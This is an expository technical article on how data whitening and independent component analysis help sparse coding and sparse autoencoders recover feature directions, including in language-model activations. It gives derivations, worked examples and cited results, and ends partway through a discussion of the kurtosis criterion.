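# Data whitening and independent component analysis for recovering sparse features: why they help and where they stop helping

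## The problem of recovering hidden features from mixed measurements

Whitening and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods for analyzing measurements that mix several hidden quantities. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the measured dimensions uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. ICA looks for directions along which the data are statistically independent, usually after whitening. Signal-processing researchers developed ICA from the 1980s onwards for problems such as separating overlapping voices, and both methods later became common in the analysis of brain recordings and images. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have applied them to activations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally at each position in a text.

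In all of these settings the hidden quantities, or features, are what the researcher wants, and the measurements are all that the researcher has.

### The mixing model

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), a review of the method, opens with the usual illustration of two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on how far each person is from it. Anyone who knew the weights could recover the voices by solving two equations for two unknowns. But the weights are unknown, so both they and the voices have to be estimated from the recordings.

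In general form the model is

x = A s = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ

Here x is the measurement, a list of d numbers, and s holds the values of the m features. The matrix A, called the dictionary or mixing matrix, has one column per feature. Column aᵢ, the direction of feature i, is what that feature adds to the measurement when its value is 1. The features are sparse, meaning that each is zero for most inputs. In an image, a feature might be an edge at a particular place and angle, and in a language model it might be the fact that the text is in French. Other names for features in neighbouring fields include "sources", "latent variables", "factors of variation" and "concepts" (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025, *From superposition to sparse codes*).

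Suppose two features have directions a₁ = (2, 2) and a₂ = (3, 1) in a two-dimensional measurement space. These are the columns of an example matrix from Hyvärinen and Oja. An input with only the first feature active gives the measurement (2, 2), one with only the second gives (3, 1), and one with both gives (5, 3), so both features contribute to both measured dimensions. If each feature is active on one input in ten, independently of the other, then 81% of inputs give zero, 18% have exactly one active feature and 1% have two. If the strength of the features also varies from input to input, almost all the non-zero points in a scatter plot fall on two lines through the origin, along (2, 2) and (3, 1), and a person could read the feature directions off the plot.

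The lines are visible because the features are sparse. They are harder to see in real data, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many features active at once, and noise, which the plain model leaves out.

### Correlation and independence

Whitening and ICA use different definitions of what it means for variables to be unrelated. The variance of a variable is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their signed distances from their means. It is positive when the variables tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), and it lies between −1 and 1.

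Mixing independent features produces correlated measurements. If the two features above are independent and each has variance 1, the first measured dimension, 2s₁ + 3s₂, has variance 4 + 9 = 13, and the second, 2s₁ + s₂, has variance 4 + 1 = 5. Their covariance is 2·2 + 3·1 = 7, so their correlation is 7/√65, or about 0.87.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two variables are independent when the value of one gives no information about the other. Formally, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. The average of h₁(y₁)h₂(y₂) then equals the average of h₁(y₁) times the average of h₂(y₂) for any functions h₁ and h₂, whereas zero correlation guarantees this only for the variables themselves. Hyvärinen and Oja give an example of two variables that are uncorrelated but dependent. Let the pair (y₁, y₂) take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1,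 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. Both means are zero and the product y₁y₂ is always zero, so the correlation is zero. But if y₁ is 1, y₂ must be 0, so the variables are dependent. Their squares also show this, because the average of y₁²y₂² is 0, while the average of y₁² times the average of y₂² is 1/4.

Rotating the axes of this example by 45 degrees removes the dependence. The four points become the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71), and the sign of one coordinate then gives no information about the sign of the other. The rotation leaves the covariances unchanged, so no method that uses only variances and covariances can distinguish the two sets of axes.

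### What counts as recovery

No method can recover every detail of the dictionary. Doubling a feature's values and halving the length of its direction vector leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or listing the features in another order. These ambiguities are harmless because each feature's vector still lies along the same line. Recovery therefore means finding the true feature directions up to order, sign and scale.

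A much larger ambiguity does matter. For any invertible m-by-m matrix R,

A s = (A R)(R⁻¹ s)

so the dictionary A R with the codes R⁻¹s reproduces every measurement exactly as well as the true dictionary with the true features. In the two-feature case, one choice of R keeps the direction (2, 2) and replaces (3, 1) with (5, 3), the sum of the two true directions. An input with only the second feature active, which measures (3, 1), now has the code (−1, 1), because (5, 3) minus (2, 2) is (3, 1). The reconstruction is perfect and one of the two directions is wrong.

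Reconstruction error cannot separate these dictionaries, but sparsity might. If each feature is active independently on a tenth of inputs, always at strength 1, the true dictionary uses an average of 0.20 non-zero entries per input and the false one uses 0.28. This difference depends on how often the features occur together. The false dictionary uses one fewer entry than the true one when both features are active, and one more when only the second is active. If the second feature appears more often with the first than without it, the false dictionary is sparser, and a method that looks for the sparsest code will return it.

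*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, separates the claim that a method has identified the right feature directions from other claims that are easily confused with it. A decoder may read a feature's value accurately, or a network may behave normally when its activations are replaced with reconstructions, but neither result establishes that the directions are correct. In a simulation, researchers can check the directions because they built the dictionary themselves. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) does this with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs learned features with true ones and averages the correlations of the pairs. In a real network the true features are unknown, so researchers use substitutes such as whether people can interpret the learned features. Klindt and colleagues defend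 that substitute on the plausible assumption that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding turns the preference for few active features into an optimisation problem. Given many measurements, it looks for a dictionary A and a code ŝ for each measurement that together minimise the total of

‖x − A ŝ‖² + λ‖ŝ‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, multiplied by a positive number λ that sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The columns of A must have length 1, since otherwise lengthening the columns and shrinking the code to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

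With a single direction, the measurement is a number x and the code is a number ŝ. The value of ŝ that minimizes (x − ŝ)² + λ|ŝ| is 0 when x is between −λ/2 and λ/2, and otherwise it is x moved towards zero by λ/2. The penalty is meant to set small values to exactly zero, but it also shrinks large ones. With λ = 0.2, for example, a true value of 1 comes back as 0.9.

Training alternates between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, the algorithm finds the best code for each measurement, and with the codes fixed, it improves the dictionary. This procedure does not require m to equal d. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case in which the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, and pointed out that the elements then necessarily overlap. An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many exact codes for the same measurement,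 and the penalty determines which one is selected. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the measurement (0.6, 0.8) can be coded as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, with an L1 penalty of 1.4, or as 1 of the third, with a penalty of 1. Sparse coding returns the third direction because it assumes that features are sparse, and this is wrong for any input where the first two features were active together.

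### Sparse autoencoders

The trouble with sparse coding is its price. The algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem for every measurement in every round of training, and again for each new measurement afterwards. A sparse autoencoder replaces the solver with a formula. It is a small neural network with one wide hidden layer, and it computes

f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first half, the encoder, produces the code f in one pass. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the measurement, and the columns of W_d are the estimated feature directions. Many papers call the hidden units "latents" to avoid assuming that they match the network's features.

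Two forms of the function σ are common. The ReLU form sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its training loss is squared error plus λ‖f‖₁, which is the sparse-coding objective with f in place of ŝ. The Top-K form keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty because k fixes the number of active units. If four hidden units receive 0.9, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, the ReLU form outputs 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, and the Top-K form with k = 2 outputs 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0.

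Sparse autoencoders are faster than sparse coding but can be less accurate. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that they cannot achieve optimal recovery in settings where sparse coding can, because a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot undo the mixing. The three directions in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show why. Suppose that one feature is active at a time, with a positive strength. A ReLU unit for (0.6, 0.8) must put positive weight on at least one of the two measured dimensions, so it also responds to (1, 0) or to (0, 1). A negative bias can remove the false response, but then the unit misses weak occurrences of its own feature. A Top-K autoencoder with k = 1 can identify the active feature in all of these cases, since the true direction always has the largest cosine with the measurement, but it outputs only one feature even when two are active.

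There is also an argument for the weak encoder, which Shi and colleagues trace to earlier work on sparse autoencoders. If extracting a feature takes an elaborate iterative solver, the network itself may be unable to use that feature, because its layers apply fairly simple operations. Proponents of this argument have not settled it empirically.

### Superposition

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal values represent. They adopted sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of analysis. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal.

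Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores x = s₁ − s₂. A decoder that reads the positive part of x as the first feature and the negative part as the second recovers both correctly unless both are active, which happens with probability p². They then cancel, leaving x = 0. This decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance for p = 0.05 and about 99% for p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains 50% no matter how rare the features are. Sparse features can therefore share a dimension with little loss of accuracy if the decoder is nonlinear.

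A neuron can respond to multiple features even without superposition. For example, if two orthogonal feature directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere and a rotation separates them completely.

This all assumes that concepts add linearly inside a network. Klindt and colleagues ran a simple check of this in an image-recognition network. In one example, the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline in the network's activations (p < 0.00001) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples are only enough evidence to treat x = A s as a reasonable starting point for activations.

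### Where whitening and ICA come in

The classical methods, whitening and ICA, each narrow the possibilities for the matrix R from the discussion of recovery. Whitening uses only variances and covariances. If there are as many features as dimensions and the features are uncorrelated, it narrows R from any invertible matrix to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. In two dimensions, this leaves one unknown angle instead of four unknown numbers, and Hyvärinen and Oja say whitening solves half of the ICA problem. ICA then finds the angle from the shapes of the distributions, which works when the features are independent and non-Gaussian.

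Neither method in its classical form is designed for superposition. ICA returns at most d directions, and in the one-dimensional example above, whitening only rescales x. Whitening can still prepare data for methods that learn overcomplete dictionaries. It has long been standard in classical sparse coding, but Sarawatula and Klindt argue that people who train sparse autoencoders have largely overlooked it.

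ICA and sparse coding can find different features even when there are no more features than dimensions. The coordinates of the four points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are already uncorrelated with equal variances, so whitening only rescales them. Sparse coding with two directions keeps the original axes, on which every point has a single non-zero coordinate. ICA rotates the axes by 45 degrees, because the coordinates are independent only at that angle. If the hidden features are two variables that are never active together, only sparse coding recovers them.

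## Theory: how whitening makes overlapping feature directions orthogonal

Whitening can make overlapping feature directions perpendicular even when those directions are unknown. They become exactly perpendicular when there are as many features as dimensions (m = d), the features are uncorrelated, and the measurements contain no noise.

### The procedure

Whitening has five steps.

1. Compute the mean μ of the measurements and subtract it from each of them.
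2. Estimate the covariance matrix C, a d-by-d table with the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions elsewhere. For n measurements, C is the sum of the products (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ divided by n − 1.
3. Factor C as U Λ Uᵀ, its eigendecomposition. The columns of U are the principal directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, which are the variances of the data along the principal directions.
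4. Rotate the data onto the principal directions by computing Uᵀ(x − μ). The new coordinates are uncorrelated, but their variances still differ.
5. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, √λᵢ.

In one line, the whitened measurement is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

If a sparse feature is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, subtracting the mean makes it slightly negative on the inputs where it was zero. Hyvärinen and Oja correct for this at the end by adding A⁻¹μ back to the estimated features, and a sparse autoencoder can make the same correction with its bias terms.

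A common shortcut is to standardise the data, which means dividing each measured dimension by its own standard deviation. This equalises the variances but leaves the correlations in place.

### PCA whitening and ZCA whitening

The formula above is PCA whitening, named after principal component analysis, which uses the same rotation. ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase component analysis") adds a final rotation back to the original axes:

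z = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ) = C^(−1/2) (x − μ)

PCA and ZCA whitening are two of infinitely many ways to whiten data. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that a matrix W whitens the data whenever WᵀW = C⁻¹, and that every such matrix has the form Q C^(−1/2), where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. PCA whitening sets Q to Uᵀ, and ZCA whitening sets it to the identity matrix I.

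Of all whitening transforms, ZCA changes the data least. The average squared distance between a centred measurement and its whitened version is d plus the sum of the eigenvalues, minus twice the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Q C^(1/2). The trace equals the sum of √λᵢ Bᵢᵢ, where B = UᵀQU. Since B is orthogonal, its diagonal entries are at most 1, so the distance is smallest when B, and therefore Q, is the identity. PCA whitening instead captures as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates. Kessy and colleagues recommend computing either version from the correlation matrix, so that the result does not depend on the units of the measurements.

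The choice between PCA and ZCA whitening doesn't affect the angles between feature directions, because the two differ only by a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. ICA therefore works equally well with either. The choice matters for methods that treat coordinates individually, such as image filters that look at neighbouring pixels. An image is still recognisable after ZCA whitening but not after PCA whitening (*Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening*, 2020). PCA whitening makes it easier to discard weak components, because it keeps them in separate coordinates. Authors do not always use the names consistently. Sarawatula and Klindt use the PCA formula for language-model activations and the ZCA formula in a simulation, and call both "PCA whitening".

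### Why the directions become orthogonal

Let s stand for the centred features, and suppose that they are uncorrelated. Since their scale is arbitrary, let each have variance 1. The average of s sᵀ is then the identity matrix, so the covariance of the measurements is

C = A (average of s sᵀ) Aᵀ = A Aᵀ

Whitening turns the dictionary A into B = C^(−1/2) A, and

B Bᵀ = C^(−1/2) A Aᵀ C^(−1/2) = C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I

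Since B is square, BᵀB = I as well. The entries of BᵀB are the inner products between pairs of whitened feature directions, so every direction now has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. PCA whitening gives UᵀB, which is orthogonal for the same reason.

If the feature directions were perpendicular and of length 1, A Aᵀ would be the identity and the measured dimensions would be uncorrelated. When features have equal strength, correlation between measured dimensions therefore comes from overlapping directions, and a transformation that removes all of the correlation also removes the overlap. Features of unequal strength can produce correlations without any overlap. For example, the perpendicular directions (2, 2) and (1, −1) give the two dimensions a covariance of 3. Whitening then makes the lengths equal and keeps the right angle.

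Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, derive the same result in a different way that shows what whitening leaves undone. Any square matrix A can be written as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors, the singular values. The covariance is then U S² Uᵀ. V cancels out, so the covariance determines only U and S. Whitening reduces the dictionary to U Vᵀ (or just Vᵀ with the PCA formula), and independent component analysis is then used to find V.

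A general d-by-d dictionary has d² unknowns. Whitening makes the dictionary orthogonal, which leaves d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For activations with 768 dimensions, the number of unknowns falls from 589,824 to 294,528. The difference, 295,296, is slightly more than half of the original unknowns and equals the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix. Whitening removes these unknowns with a standard matrix computation, but finding the rest requires a search.

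The proof requires the features to be uncorrelated, but they don't have to be sparse or independent, and they can even be Gaussian. If two features tend to occur together, whitening removes that correlation too and leaves their directions at an angle other than 90 degrees. The proof also requires m = d, because B Bᵀ = I implies BᵀB = I only for a square matrix.

In a finite sample the features are never exactly uncorrelated, so whitening makes their directions only approximately perpendicular. Sun and colleagues write the whitened data as U Vᵀs plus a small error matrix times s, and prove that with enough samples the error does not change the overall shape of the search problem that follows. Their guarantee requires more samples when A is badly conditioned, meaning its largest singular value is much greater than its smallest.

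### A worked example

Take two features with directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, which corresponds to about 37 degrees. The dictionary and the covariance matrix are

A = [[1, 0.8], [0, 0.6]] and C = A Aᵀ = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]]

The eigenvalues of C are 1.8 and 0.2, so its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is 9. The high-variance axis is (3, 1)/√10, the direction of the sum a₁ + a₂, and the low-variance axis is (1, −3)/√10, the direction of the difference a₁ − a₂.

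Along these two axes, a₁ has coordinates (0.949, 0.316) and a₂ has coordinates (0.949, −0.316), so the features differ only on the low-variance axis. Whitening divides the high-variance coordinate by √1.8 and the low-variance coordinate by √0.2. This stretches the difference between the features by a factor of 3 relative to the component they share, which widens the angle between them to exactly 90 degrees.

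| Treatment | Direction of feature 1 | Direction of feature 2 | Cosine | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 9 |
| Standardising | (0.78, 0) | (0.62, 1.00) | 0.53 | 4.3 |
| PCA whitening | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 1 |
| ZCA whitening | (0.89, −0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0 | 1 |

If two unit-length directions have a positive cosine c between them, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the condition number is (1 + c)/(1 − c). A cosine of 0.99 gives a condition number of 199.

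### Effects on learning

The condition number affects how fast an algorithm can learn. Suppose that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest, trains a linear readout wᵀx to estimate one feature. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each step of size h multiplies the remaining error in w along principal direction i by 1 − hλᵢ. A large h overshoots in the high-variance directions, while a small h makes slow progress in the low-variance ones. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) shows that the best h multiplies the error in the slowest directions by 1 − 2/(1 + κ) per step, where κ is the condition number.

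In the worked example, κ = 9 and the factor is 0.8, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 31 steps. With a cosine of 0.99, it takes 688. After whitening, κ = 1 and one step is enough. The number of steps grows almost exactly in proportion to the condition number, in line with earlier analyses by Haykin and LeCun that *Feature Whitening via Gradient Transformation for Improved Convergence* (2020) cites.

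In *A sparse code increases the speed and efficiency of neuro-dynamic programming* (2020), a linear network learned six tracking tasks at least ten times more slowly from the pixels of natural images than from a sparse code of the same images. The paper attributes the slower learning to correlations between pixels, but a sparse code also differs from raw pixels in other ways, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that whitening helps.

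The calculation also covers only part of what a sparse autoencoder or a sparse-coding algorithm does, because neither has a quadratic loss overall. It applies directly to the step of sparse coding that fits the codes while the dictionary is fixed. In that step, the reconstruction error is quadratic in the codes, with curvature given by AᵀA, which has the same eigenvalues as C when m = d.

Whitening can also change which solution an algorithm finds. Consider an algorithm that seeks the unit-length readout w whose output wᵀx has the smallest average absolute value, an L1 measure of sparsity. To isolate feature 1, w must be perpendicular to a₂, which gives w = (0.6, −0.8) and an output of 0.6s₁. Suppose each feature is active on 20% of inputs, independently of the other, and is equally likely to be 2.24 or −2.24 when active, so its variance is 1. The average absolute output of this correct readout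 is then 0.27.

The low-variance axis has the lowest L1 score of any readout of length 1. Its output, 0.316(s₁ − s₂), is a mixture of the two features that is non-zero on 34% of inputs, compared with 20% for a single feature, but its average absolute value is only 0.25. The search therefore returns this mixture, because the L1 score depends on the size of the output as well as on how often it is zero, and outputs along a low-variance axis are small. After whitening, every readout of length 1 has output variance 1. The correct readouts then score 0.45 and the mixture (s₁ − s₂)/√2 scores 0.57, so the search returns a true feature.

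How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are and how much their directions overlap. If the features in the example are active on 10% of inputs, the correct readout and the mixture are nearly tied even before whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt found a similar mismatch between sparsity and correct directions in their two-dimensional simulation, and whitening removed it. For higher dimensions, Sun and colleagues proved that every local minimum of a smoothed L1 score is close to a true feature direction or its negative, provided the dictionary is orthogonal, the features are independent and sparse enough, and there is enough data. They whiten the data to bring other square dictionaries close to the orthogonal case.

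Squared reconstruction error has the opposite bias, since errors along high-variance directions add more to the total. Variance can be extremely uneven in language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A few enormous values cause this, and in some models they occur mainly at the first position of a text. Their sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), smaller models with one, two and four layers also have very uneven variances across their measured dimensions, and whitening makes these variances much more even on held-out data.

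### Noise and small eigenvalues

Real measurements contain noise, which whitening amplifies along with the signal. Adding independent noise with variance 0.1 in every direction to the worked example raises the eigenvalues to 1.9 and 0.3. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is then 18 on the high-variance axis and 2 on the low-variance axis. Whitening leaves both ratios unchanged because it divides the signal and noise on each axis by the same number.

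Whitening changes each axis's share of the total variance. The low-variance axis, where noise makes up a third of the variance, goes from 14% of the total to 50%. In data with many dimensions, some directions may contain almost nothing but noise, and whitening gives them the same variance as the directions that carry the most signal. A sparse autoencoder that measures its error in whitened coordinates then has to use some of its limited number of active units to reconstruct noise.

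Sarawatula and Klindt suggest this may be why whitening slightly worsened reconstruction in their experiments. However, they transform each reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the training error, which restores the original weighting of the directions in that error. Only the encoder and the sparsity penalty work on equally weighted directions, so the explanation applies less directly to their set-up than to one that measures the error in whitened coordinates.

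Noise also makes the orthogonality inexact. The covariance matrix is now A Aᵀ plus 0.1 times the identity, and whitening with it leaves a cosine of 0.17 between the two feature directions. If the noise variance is known, subtracting it from the eigenvalues before rescaling makes the directions orthogonal again, but the noise on the low-variance axis then has half the variance of the signal.

The usual remedy is to add a constant ε to every eigenvalue and divide by √(λᵢ + ε) instead of √λᵢ. Directions with variance far above ε are almost fully whitened, while those with variance far below it keep a small variance. In images, fine detail has the least variance, so adding ε suppresses it, as a low-pass filter would. Adding ε also leaves the feature directions only approximately orthogonal. With ε = 0.1 and no noise, the variances in the worked example become 0.95 and 0.67, and the cosine is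 again 0.17.

The constant ε has to suit the whole range of eigenvalues, which is difficult when one is much larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan tested whitening with ε equal to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other eigenvalues add up to only about a thousandth of the largest, so at most a dozen or so can exceed ε. The transformation therefore mostly shrinks the dominant direction and leaves the differences among the weakest ones in place.

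Their results fit this reading. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this partial whitening reduced the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction from 32.3% to 19.6%, and setting the dominant direction aside during training reduced it to about 20%. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening raised or lowered the same measure by less than 2% of its value. These figures measure reconstruction, so they don't show whether the learned directions were closer to the true ones.

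Shrinkage, a closely related remedy, replaces C with a weighted average of C and a multiple of the identity matrix, usually the average eigenvalue times I. Apart from an overall scale factor, this is the same as adding a constant to every eigenvalue, with the constant set relative to the typical variance. Statisticians use shrinkage mainly to counter sampling error, which spreads the estimated eigenvalues apart. Even if the true covariance is the identity, a large sample with ten independent measurements per dimension yields eigenvalues from about 0.47 to 1.73, and whitening rescales the data to correct for these spurious differences. With fewer measurements than dimensions, some estimated eigenvalues are exactly zero and full whitening is impossible.

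The most drastic option is to drop the components with the smallest eigenvalues. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend this to reduce noise and prevent ICA from overfitting. In one application, they reduced weekly cash-flow data from 40 shops over 140 weeks to five principal components before running ICA.

Dropping components is safe only if the discarded directions contain little that distinguishes the features. In the worked example, the two feature directions have the same coordinate, 0.949, on the high-variance axis and differ only on the low-variance axis. Removing that axis makes them identical, and no later method can separate them. The low-variance axis's eigenvalue, 0.2, is not enough to identify this problem, because an axis of pure noise could have the same variance.

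## Theory: how independent component analysis finds the remaining rotation

With as many features as dimensions, uncorrelated features and no noise, whitening turns the measurements into

z = Q s

where the columns of the orthogonal matrix Q are the whitened feature directions, and each feature in s has mean 0 and variance 1. ICA has to find Q, a rotation that may include a reflection.

### Why covariances and Gaussian features are not enough

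The covariance matrix of z is Q Qᵀ, which equals the identity for every orthogonal Q, so all rotations fit the covariances equally well. Principal component analysis has the same limit because it can impose independence only up to the second order (Comon, 1994, *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*).

If the features are independent Gaussians, no other statistic helps either. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so z has exactly the same distribution as s, and even infinite data would give no information about the angle.

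In a scatter plot of whitened data, two sparse features form a cross whose arms point along the feature directions. Two uniformly distributed features fill a square whose sides are parallel to those directions, and two Gaussian features form a round cloud. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, plotted 1,000 samples of several such pairs, mixed along directions about 56 degrees apart. Whitening made the two directions perpendicular again, even for the Gaussian pair. But every rotation of the whitened Gaussian pair gives independent outputs, so an observer can't find the feature directions from the data alone.

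### Comon's theorem

Comon proved that the Gaussian case is essentially the only obstacle. Suppose the features are mutually independent, none is constant, at most one is Gaussian, and the dictionary A is invertible. If applying an invertible matrix to the measurements gives outputs that are independent of each other, then those outputs are the features in some order, each multiplied by a constant.

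The features' order, sign and scale remain undetermined, but fixing their variances at 1 settles the scale. The features do not have to be sparse, and the researcher does not have to know their distributions. The features must be mutually independent, but the outputs only need to be independent in pairs.

The proof relies on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the two sums are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. For two features and a rotation that is wrong by an angle θ, the sums are

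y₁ = cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂ and y₂ = −sin θ · s₁ + cos θ · s₂

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, all four weights are non-zero, so the outputs are dependent if either feature is non-Gaussian. In higher dimensions, any orthogonal matrix that does more than reorder the features and flip their signs spreads at least two features across more than one output, and the outputs can be independent only if those features are Gaussian.

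Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*, gave a simpler proof, based on the fact that variables are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of their log density is diagonal. In two dimensions the argument takes a few lines. Let g₁ and g₂ be the log densities of the two features. Differentiating the log density of the outputs once by y₁ and once by y₂ gives

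cos θ sin θ · (g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁))

If the outputs are independent, this must be zero everywhere. At a wrong angle, that requires g₁″(s₁) to equal g₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂, which is possible only if both are the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so the distribution is Gaussian.

This calculation requires smooth densities, and a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have a smooth density. The Darmois-Skitovich theorem covers such features because its proof uses characteristic functions, which exist for every distribution. The logarithm of the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the sum of the logarithms of their characteristic functions. If the two outputs are also independent, these terms must rearrange into one function for each output. Pavan and Miranda show that this forces the logarithms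 to be polynomials, and that only Gaussian and constant variables have that property.

When several features are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the others. Hyvärinen and Oja describe a version of the method that finds the non-Gaussian directions one at a time and treats the rest as Gaussian noise. The rule that at most one feature can be Gaussian applies only when there are no more features than dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) derives a different condition for when there are more features than dimensions.

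### The kurtosis criterion

Comon's theorem guarantees that the right rotation is unique, but an algorithm also needs a score that improves as it approaches that rotation. A readout y = wᵀz, where w has length 1, can be written in terms of the features as y = uᵀs, where u = Qᵀw also has length 1. The readout isolates feature i when uᵢ is 1 or −1 and every other entry of u is zero.

By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, and a mixture of even two features is usually closer to Gaussian than either feature alone. ICA therefore looks for the readout whose output is least Gaussian. The oldest measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a variable that is usually near zero but occasionally large.

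For two independent features, the average of y⁴ is

u₁⁴ E[s₁⁴] + 6u₁²u₂² + u₂⁴ E[s₂⁴]

where E stands for the average. The terms with odd powers vanish because the features have mean zero. Since u₁² + u₂² = 1, the number 3 equals 3(u₁² + u₂²)², or 3u₁⁴ + 6u₁²u₂² + 3u₂⁴. Subtracting it cancels the middle term. The same cancellation happens with any number of features, so if feature i has excess kurtosis κᵢ,

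excess kurtosis of y = Σ uᵢ⁴ κᵢ

Suppose every feature has the same positive kurtosis κ. Because u has unit length, each uᵢ⁴ is at most uᵢ², and the sum of uᵢ⁴ is at most 1. The sum reaches 1 only when a single entry is ±1 and the rest are zero, so the kurtosis of a readout is highest exactly at the true feature directions. When the features have different positive values of κᵢ, each feature direction is still a local maximum, but the kurtosis differs between them. For features with negative kurtosis, algorithms maximise the absolute value of the kurtosis.

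Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs and, when active, equal √10 or −√10 equally often. Each feature has variance 0.1 × 10 = 1 and average fourth power 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its excess kurtosis is 10 − 3 = 7. A readout at 45 degrees has u₁⁴ = u₂⁴ = 1/4, so its excess kurtosis is 7/4 + 7/4 = 3.5.

The average absolute value, the L1 measure of sparsity, gives the same directions. It is 0.1 × 3.16 = 0.316 for an aligned readout. At 45 degrees, exactly one feature is active on 18% of inputs, and the output has size 2.24. Both are active on 1% of inputs, and the output is 4.47 or −4.47 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ. The average is therefore higher, at 0.18 × 2.24 + 0.005 × 4.47, or about 0.425.

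| Angle from a feature direction | Excess kurtosis | Mean absolute value | Inputs with non-zero output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7.0 | 0.316 | 10% |
| 15° | 6.1 | 0.379 | 19% |
| 30° | 4.4 | 0.416 | 19% |
| 45° | 3.5 | 0.425 | 18.5% |

Unlike the other score, the mean absolute value dips slightly at 45 degrees, where features of equal strength and opposite sign cancel exactly. It falls from a peak of 0.4254 at 42 degrees to 0.4249 at 45 degrees. A search that started within three degrees of 45 degrees would settle on the mixture. The dip occurs because the strengths are fixed, and it disappears if the strengths of the active features follow a Gaussian distribution.

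A more serious difficulty is that excess kurtosis shrinks quickly as more features enter the mixture. A readout that weights 768 such features equally has an excess kurtosis of 7/768, or about 0.009, and a randomly chosen readout has an expected value of about 0.027. With n measurements, the sampling error of kurtosis for a nearly Gaussian output is about √(24/n), so it takes about 32,000 measurements to reduce the error to 0.027. In high dimensions, a search that starts from a random readout therefore starts where the score is nearly flat.

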